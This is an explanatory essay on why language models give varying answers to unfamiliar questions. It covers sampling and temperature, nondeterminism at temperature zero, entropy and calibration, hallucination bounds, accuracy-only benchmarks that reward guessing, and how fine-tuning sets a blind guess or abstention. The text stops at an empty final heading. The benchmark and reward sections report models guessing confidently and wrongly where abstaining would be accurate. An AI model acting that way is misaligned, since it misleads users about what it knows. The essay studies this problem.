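# Output variability and model confidence when language models face unfamiliar inputs

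## How one question yields many answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, predicts text by computing how likely each possible continuation of the given words is. If a user asks a chatbot the same question several times in fresh conversations, the answers may agree or vary. Researchers treat this variation as a rough sign of the model's knowledge of the subject, and some ask whether a model that always gives the same answer has something like a belief. Both uses require some idea of where the variation comes from.

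In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, telling it to answer in day-month form and only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that a widely used chatbot also gave three wrong birthdays for him, and three wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation. By contrast, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

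### From scores to a sampled answer

A model builds its answer out of tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. That probably helps to explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the name contains. (It contains one.)

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with logit zᵢ,

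probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

The decoder is the software that then picks a token. In sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the draw as a lookup in which the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose segment contains that number. The decoder appends the token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The randomness enters at the draw, since the scores come from fixed arithmetic. A run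 with the same scores and the same pseudo-random numbers will reproduce the same text.

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the first row below. Temperature 0.5 doubles every logit before the same calculation.

| Logits | Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
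|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, a model sampling at temperature 1 would pick the first about 67 times in 100 runs. With logits 8, 1 and 0, it would pick a different token about once in 800 runs. A familiar question roughly resembles the second case, and its answer hardly varies even at a higher temperature. At temperature 2, the leading token would still keep 95% of the probability, because temperature only scales the differences between logits the model has already computed.

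Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. Software usually treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With p at 0.9, the logits 2, 1 and 0 leave two tokens, with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The logits 8, 1 and 0 leave only one, so sampling always picks the same token.

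### Wording and meaning

The model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so two runs that differ by a single word can go on to produce very different answers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens. At ordinary settings, two long answers will seldom match word for word, regardless of what the model knows.

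Most of that variation is harmless. "He was born on 3 July" and "His birthday is July 3rd" are the same answer in different words, while "3 July" and "15 June" are different answers. The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to whether the answer has changed. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) writing a database query. One run selects customers whose status is "active", and another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending", so a single extra status word changes which customers the query returns.

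A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all the answers it could produce to one prompt, with the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer added together. The probability of any one text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "3 July" has probability 0.05, "July 3rd" has probability 0.03, and no other wording is possible, the answer has probability 0.08. Real answers have too many possible wordings to list, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling many replies and grouping them by meaning.

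### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same prompt, although it should give the same text every time. The best-known measurement is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is a borough of New York City, so at least this first difference was one of wording.

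The cause is how computers add. They store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics chip and got identical results down to the last bit. It found little support for the popular explanation that the chip's many cores finish, and so add, in an unpredictable order.

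A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. The order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size, so the last digits of the logits shift slightly. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, the shift can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may change too. When Thinking Machines swapped in routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The routines were slower, though, and in a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning.

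*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B under greedy decoding, first alone and then in four different batches. The output departed from the solo run at token 58 in a batch of eight identical copies, but matched it in the three larger batches. A single prompt can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the effect is haphazard. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the same numerical shifts can change what a model samples above temperature zero.

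Repeated answers show the distribution of a model's answers only if they are sampled. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, however narrow its lead, so the split of 992 to 8 doesn't estimate the model's probabilities. It reflects how often traffic changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked first. Perfect agreement at temperature zero is also weak evidence of confidence. With logits 2, 1 and 0, greedy decoding returns the first token on every run, although a third of the probability lies on the other two.

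Users can no longer choose the sampling settings on several commercial models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any non-default temperature or top-p, and temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. The thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum includes an error message limiting a GPT-5 model to the default temperature of 1. Users can still sample several answers from such models by repeating a question, but only at the company's settings.

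### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and indifference

An unfamiliar question has an ordinary form, but its answer depends on facts the model did not learn well in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. A question about Kalai's birthday is one example. The model has seen many other birthdays, so it can produce a well-formed date without having learned this one. Some researchers call the result confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers to the same factual query, and interprets the inconsistency as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

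That inference needs care, because answers can conflict for other reasons. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, and a model that has learned both correct answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, may alternate between them. "Pick a number between 1 and 10" has no correct answer, and a model that returns 7 on one run and 4 on the next may be indifferent, meaning it has no preference. OpenAI draws part of this distinction when it lists unavailable information, ambiguity and the limited thinking abilities of small models as separate reasons why some questions have no determinable answer. The miscounted Ds look closer to the last of these than to a missing fact, since Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counts them reliably.

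A practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would make the answers converge. Getting the date from a search or a document would do it for Kalai's birthday. Adding "the country" to the prompt would do it for Georgia, with no new information about any capital. The answers don't need to converge for the number between 1 and 10, though an instruction to pick the lowest would make them.

Real questions can combine these causes. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT said the letters can mean different things depending on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek proposed "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. The question lacked context and the models seem to have lacked the fact as well, so it would have been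 better to ask for context or say "I don't know".

### Entropy, confidence and calibration

The usual measure of how widely a distribution spreads is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the same answer comes up every time and 1 when the answers split evenly between two options. In the worked example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 1.2 bits at temperature 1, and logits of 8, 1 and 0 give about 0.015. A model that spread its guesses evenly over all 365 dates would reach 8.5 bits. Entropy measures only the spread of answers, so an even split between Tbilisi and Atlanta and an even split between two invented birthdays both have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the causes differ.

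Low entropy is one thing people mean when they call a model confident, and the literature uses the word in at least four ways. Suppose a model answers "15 June". Its token probability is the probability it computed for the tokens in that reply. This applies only to that exact wording, and reading it requires access to the model's scores. Its sampled agreement is the share of repeated answers that mean the same thing, so if four of ten replies mean 15 June, agreement is 40%. Its stated confidence is what it writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". That figure is also made of sampled tokens, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the other numbers. Researchers can also look for patterns that go with right and wrong answers in the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes before producing the logits. Earlier work cited by Kalai and colleagues found useful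 signals about accuracy both in models' replies when asked and in their internal activity.

Whether any of these numbers can be trusted depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration does not require a model to be right often. A model asked for people's birthdays would be calibrated if it gave each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, but its answers would be wrong nearly every time.

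Training can also make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and wording hardly varies. GPT-4 was well calibrated straight after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for preferred responses.

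## Why missing facts leave a model with a spread of guesses

Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to whatever text actually comes next. The penalty for each piece of text is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave it, and the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. A model that gave the true continuation a probability of 90% pays 0.1. At 1% it pays 4.6 and at 0.01% it pays 9.2, so it is expensive to all but rule out something that turns out to be true. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

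Suppose the text is about to state the birthday of someone the model has never encountered, and nothing so far hints at the date. If the model gives each of 365 days a probability of 1/365, its log loss is ln 365, or about 5.9 nats, whatever the date is. If it puts 90% on one day and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining 364, its loss is 0.1 nats the one time in 365 that day is right and 8.2 nats otherwise, for an average of about 8.2. Partial knowledge narrows the best spread, so a model that has learned only that the person was born in autumn does best by dividing its probability evenly among 91 days.

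| How the model spreads its probability | Average loss (nats) | Chance of being right | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 365 days | 5.9 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 90% on one arbitrary day | 8.2 | 0.3% | 81% |
| Evenly over the 91 days of autumn, for someone born in autumn | 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the 365 days of the year is right as often as one that arbitrarily favours a single day, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. But two samples from the even spread agree only once in 365 times, while two from the model with a favourite day would agree 81% of the time, which a user could easily mistake for knowledge. Pretraining discourages such favourites, because a strong preference for one date raises the loss unless the text supports it. This is the main reason to read disagreement between samples as a sign of a missing fact.

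DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai fit this account, since three draws from an even spread would all differ 99% of the time. But they would also all differ 72% of the time if the model chose evenly among only ten dates, so three answers are too few to establish the shape of the spread.

### How much a model has not seen

Predicting how often a model will make things up requires knowing how much its training text left out, which is hard to count directly. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used a statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It puts the chance that the next item in a sample will be new at roughly the share of the sample so far made up of items that have appeared exactly once.

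If a training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, then a statement picked at random has a 20% chance of being about someone who appears in none of the other 999. The next statement from the same source should therefore be about a new person about 20% of the time. A base model that imitates the source will write about new people at roughly the same rate, but it hasn't seen their birthdays, so nearly all of those statements will be false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

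The 200 once-seen facts are used only to estimate how many other facts the text never mentioned, so the estimate would still hold if a model memorised all 200.

Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The proof rests on these assumptions:

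- The documents are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the model generates text without a prompt.
- Each document contains at most one fact of the kind in question, and all the facts in the training text are true.
- Far more plausible statements are false than true. For birthdays alone there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.
- The facts are arbitrary. After training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true, and equally likely on average to turn up in new text. (A looser version lets some be likelier than others, at the price of a weaker bound.)

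Several of these assumptions are false of real training text, which contains errors and changes over time. Most of them make the model's task easier, though, so a bound that holds under them should also hold in messier conditions. The last assumption is an exception because patterns can help a model infer facts it hasn't read. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model can infer tomorrow's lunch, and Kalai and Vempala accept that models may hallucinate less where such patterns exist.

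### From generating to judging

The 2023 proof did not cover prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 with a more general argument that links writing true statements to recognising them.

They turn the language model into a judge. Half the statements put before the judge are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. The judge accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/m, where m is the number of plausible falsehoods. With v for the number of valid statements, the result is

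error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − v/m − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. The proof deals with the judge's two kinds of mistake in turn. Any falsehood that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2m) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/m, so each wrong acceptance counts at least double among generated errors. True statements that the judge wrongly rejects each have a probability of at most 1/m, and so at most v/m in total. If low-probability statements as a group are as common in the model's output as in real text, falsehoods must make up the difference. The term δ is there in case the group's total is off.

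In the birthday example, the minimum error rate is very close to the actual one. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong about all the true statements, which are half the test, and its error rate is 1/2. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.725% for the model, whose actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

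A judge can fail for reasons other than missing facts. The language models of the 1980s that predicted each word from the previous two could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" was not one of those two words. By the same mathematics, they must get at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text they are trained on. But spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that a model can learn, so the judge does well and the model seldom makes mistakes.

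For arbitrary facts, the proof has one further step. The correct answer to a question that the training text never answered has no influence on the finished model, so one can imagine chance picking that answer after training ends. The judge then does no better than a coin toss on those questions. Doubling its error rate of one half gives the whole share of unanswered questions, which the once-seen share estimates. In Kalai and colleagues' version of 2026, with a probability of at least 99%,

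error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, and m is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. This version assumes that each question has one correct answer, which chance picks evenly from a fixed set of options and independently of all other questions. It also assumes one way of writing each answer, no errors in the training data, and questions at test time that follow the same distribution as those in training.

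With s at 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%, less δ. A million give about 8%, and ten thousand give no bound. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be much improved. They describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and divides its guesses evenly among the options for everything else. Its error rate is at most about s.

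### Calibration and abstention

The bounds all subtract miscalibration, so they constrain only models that are close to calibrated. Calibration here has a narrower sense than usual, meaning that the share of the model's output above the probability threshold matches the share of real text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the two shares close. If the statements above the threshold had too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the loss, and training that has reached a minimum has already made such a simple correction.

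A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated in this sense. Suppose birthday questions in the training text are followed by a date 95% of the time and by "I don't know" the other 5%. A model that always abstains has a δ of 0.95, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero. Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text would not have the same effect. A calibrated model would abstain about as often as people in the text do, but their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's, and it would still guess the rest of the time.

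Hallucination is not inevitable, despite the title of Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if they were set to say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala suggest that GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning because the training reduced its hallucinations. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since the GPT-4 charts come from multiple-choice questions rather than freely generated statements.

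Bad calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. The model with a 90% favourite day is badly calibrated and still wrong 364 times in 365. Das and Srivastava (2026) found in *Innovation* that the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation, drives hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. Hallucination requires innovation, because everything in the training data is true. Innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, because true statements are a tiny share of the unseen ones and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. More training data alone cannot remove the errors while innovation continues. The result also assumes that no unseen statement is likelier to be true than another, so it does not apply to a model that works out a new sum correctly.

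### Errors the bound does not explain

The theory is better at identifying which kinds of fact are at risk than at predicting an error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried treating the 2023 bound as an equation, with one fixed weight for facts seen once and another for miscalibration, but the weights varied significantly with the class of model, its capacity and the data. Kalai and colleagues say the study largely corroborates the relationship, which can hold even if the weights vary. The miscalibration term also depends on the true distribution of facts, which nobody can observe for a commercial chatbot.

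Invented references are harder to explain this way. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as its authors' web pages, indexes and other papers' bibliographies. The share of papers seen only once in training should therefore be low, and so should the minimum error rate, yet fabricated citations are among the best-known failures of language models. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound leaves room for other causes, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The theorem still holds, but counting occurrences cannot explain why a model fails on a fact that appeared many times in its training data, or why it might give the same wrong answer every time.

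The proofs also don't cover errors in the training text, because they assume there are none. If the text repeats a popular misconception often enough, a model that predicts the text well will give that misconception high probability. Most samples would then agree on the same falsehood, unlike the scattered guesses about birthdays.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

The bounds apply to base models. Post-training could teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" where the base model would guess, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing largely to how developers score their models.

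Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining however small p is. Over 10,000 birthday questions, a model that guessed at random would score about 27 points on average, and one that always answered "I don't know" would score zero. This scoring also favours giving the likeliest answer every time. If a model's probabilities for three answers are 40%, 30% and 30%, and they are accurate, sampling from them will be right 34% of the time, while always giving the first answer will be right 40% of the time. Fine-tuning with such a reward could therefore narrow the spread of answers without adding any knowledge.

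Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common this scoring is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations, so it too may reward making something up. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests accept "I don't know" as a correct answer, but developers advertised their scores on these prominent ones.

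The paper also compares two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstains far more often. The researchers ran each model on the questions as written, then again with a note saying that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
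|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score had reflected a willingness to abstain rather than less knowledge. Its abstentions were also well placed. The note turned about 62% of the questions from abstentions into answers but raised the share of right answers by only 6 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct.

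As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They tested this on four leading models, with and without a safeguard that withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but also cut its errors from about 28% to 9%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

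Search engines would not remove the problem. They help with facts that someone has published, but a model that searches and finds nothing must still choose between guessing and abstaining, and ordinary scoring still favours a guess. A stronger objection is that the experiment shows only that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard, not that they did discourage anyone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. It is also unclear how well models that abstain when told the penalty for mistakes would behave in ordinary use, where users rarely state one.

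### How often current models guess

Some newer benchmarks do penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) tests factual recall and takes points off for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A rate of 90% therefore means that the model nearly always guesses when it lacks the answer, but the rate does not measure how often it lacks one.

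Models now differ widely on this measure. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model in late 2025. Two variants of Google's Gemini 4 have rates of 4% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test launched in October 2026. The newer version drops questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that change is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

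Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the same test with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, but it is not the model that guesses least. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model gets about 12% wrong and leaves 9% unanswered or partly answered. It therefore still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had 67% right and a net score of 43 in Artificial Analysis' September results on the older questions, which implies about 24% wrong.

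Small models can have very low rates. The lowest in the September results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than leading models. Kalai and colleagues had noted that limits can be easier to recognise when knowledge is scarce. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to determine whether that is enough to answer.

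Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

If a user repeats an unfamiliar question, a model that guesses will tend to reveal that it lacks the fact by giving conflicting answers. A model that reliably abstains will return "I don't know" every time, so its answers agree even though it also lacks the fact.

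## How fine-tuning sets the answer a model falls back on

Whether a model guesses or abstains on an unfamiliar question depends heavily on fine-tuning, the further training on selected examples that follows pretraining. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued that as questions become less familiar, a fine-tuned model's responses drift towards a default that doesn't depend on the question. In their account, the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data determine that default.

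A familiar example is easy to learn, because pretraining has already linked the question to its answer. An unfamiliar one has no such link to build on, but the model can still lower its loss by learning which responses tend to go with unfamiliar questions in general. Kang and colleagues call the best such response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the training signal for example i (a target answer or a reward rule), and L is the loss. "Argmin" picks the distribution of responses P that has the lowest total loss. The questions themselves do not appear in the formula, so the blind guess is the same for all of them.

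Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate target answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. When the model can't tell which answer is right, it minimizes its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to that answer's frequency among the targets. For example, if the target is B for half the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, a model that gives B and C 50% each has an average loss of 0.69 nats, while one that gives A, B, C and D 25% each has an average loss of 1.39 nats.

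### Changing the labels on unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, using four-option exam questions from MMLU and short-answer questions from TriviaQA. To score how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the base model a few solved examples followed by the question. On MMLU, the score was −ln of the probability that the model gave the right letter, and questions scoring above 0.36 (a probability below about 70%) counted as unfamiliar. On TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and called it unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

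In an experiment on MMLU, two models were fine-tuned on data sets that differed only in the labels on unfamiliar questions. These labels were spread evenly over the four letters in the first data set, and were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even four-way split and the second's approached half B and half C. Familiar questions made up half of each data set and had evenly spread labels, so B and C each made up only 37.5% of all labels in the second. Since the second model's predictions approached 50% for each letter instead, it seems to have learned the label frequencies among unfamiliar questions in particular.

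In the TriviaQA experiment, a model fine-tuned on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that response, rather than wrong answers, more often as familiarity fell. As a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to match the gaps in the base model's knowledge for a model to learn when to abstain.

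The table shows the values the formula gives for four-option questions once a model has shifted completely to its blind guess. These values hold if each letter is the right answer equally often in the test.

| Labels on unfamiliar examples | Blind guess | Chance of being right | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over A, B, C and D | Any letter | 25% | 25% |
| Half B, half C | B or C | 25% | 50% |
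| All B | B | 25% | 100% |
| All "I don't know" | "I don't know" | No answer given | 100% |

The same reasoning applies to labelling every unfamiliar question B, though Kang and colleagues did not try this. Fine-tuning can turn a spread of guesses into one repeated guess, or into a repeated "I don't know", without adding any knowledge.

### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and added a fifth option, E, for abstaining. In one version, abstaining also cost 3 points, while in another it cost nothing. A blind guess among four letters earns on average

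¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model that paid 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and the one that could abstain for free increasingly did so. The same happened on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is almost never right but is still worth making if abstaining costs as much as an error.

The rewards also determine when a model should answer a partly familiar question. If abstaining gets a reward of 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 60%. As on benchmarks that penalise errors, a larger penalty raises the threshold. For training that gives +1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and 100 for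 medical diagnosis, which sets it at 99%.

Unlike cross-entropy, these rewards don't favor spreading guesses across the options. If each letter is right equally often, a model that always answers C averages the same reward, −1.75, as one that picks a letter at random. Kang and colleagues' models did guess at random, but reinforcement learning could also produce a model that always makes the same blind guess.

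The same drift affects reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning when there are too many to check by hand. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Scores for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, even for wrong ones, when every unfamiliar training example was correct, and towards 0 when every one was incorrect. A reward model that drifted towards 1 would teach a chatbot to invent things, because it would give high scores to claims it could not assess.

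To avoid this, the researchers trained a reward model on answers sampled from its own base model. Those answers are most often wrong where the base model lacks knowledge, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. The researchers compared it with a second reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which has different gaps in its knowledge. In biographies written by Llama 2, the average share of true facts was 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after further training with the GPT-3.5-based reward model, and 64% after further training with the first reward model. For summaries of book and film plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog, while the model trained with the first reward model called it only a series of short films with puppets.

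### Tests on newer models

Llama 2 is now far behind current models, and Kang and colleagues acknowledged that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on Qwen3 4B, a newer model of similar size. If fine-tuning on facts the base model lacks teaches it to guess, removing those facts from the target answers should reduce guessing.

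The researchers broke each target answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions drew an answer that supported it, and no more than two drew one that contradicted it. The researchers built three data sets with the same prompts, varying only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. Each contained 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

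| Known claims in the fine-tuning answers | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each training set contained the same number of refusals, yet one model refused 214 requests and another refused four. This resembles the result with randomly placed "I don't know" labels, because when the ordinary answers also contain unknown facts, a lack of knowledge no longer predicts a refusal. That explanation doesn't fully fit the results, however, since going from 50% known claims to none made almost no difference. Average answer length also varied between the data sets, from 12.6 to 16.5 claims. In a separate experiment, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) did find that hallucination steadily worsened as the share of unknown facts rose.

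Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that fine-tuning on new facts can also make models fail on questions they previously answered correctly. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. With a million realistic names, accuracy on known facts about real places fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With codes, it fell by no more than 4 points, however many places the model was taught.

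Codes did less harm than names, which suggests that the damage didn't come only from learning to answer without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan there too. They measured the loss of known facts, while Kang and colleagues measured responses to unknown ones, so this finding doesn't refute the blind guess. But a wrong answer after fine-tuning may come from interference rather than from a default the model learned for unfamiliar questions.

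### Training models to abstain

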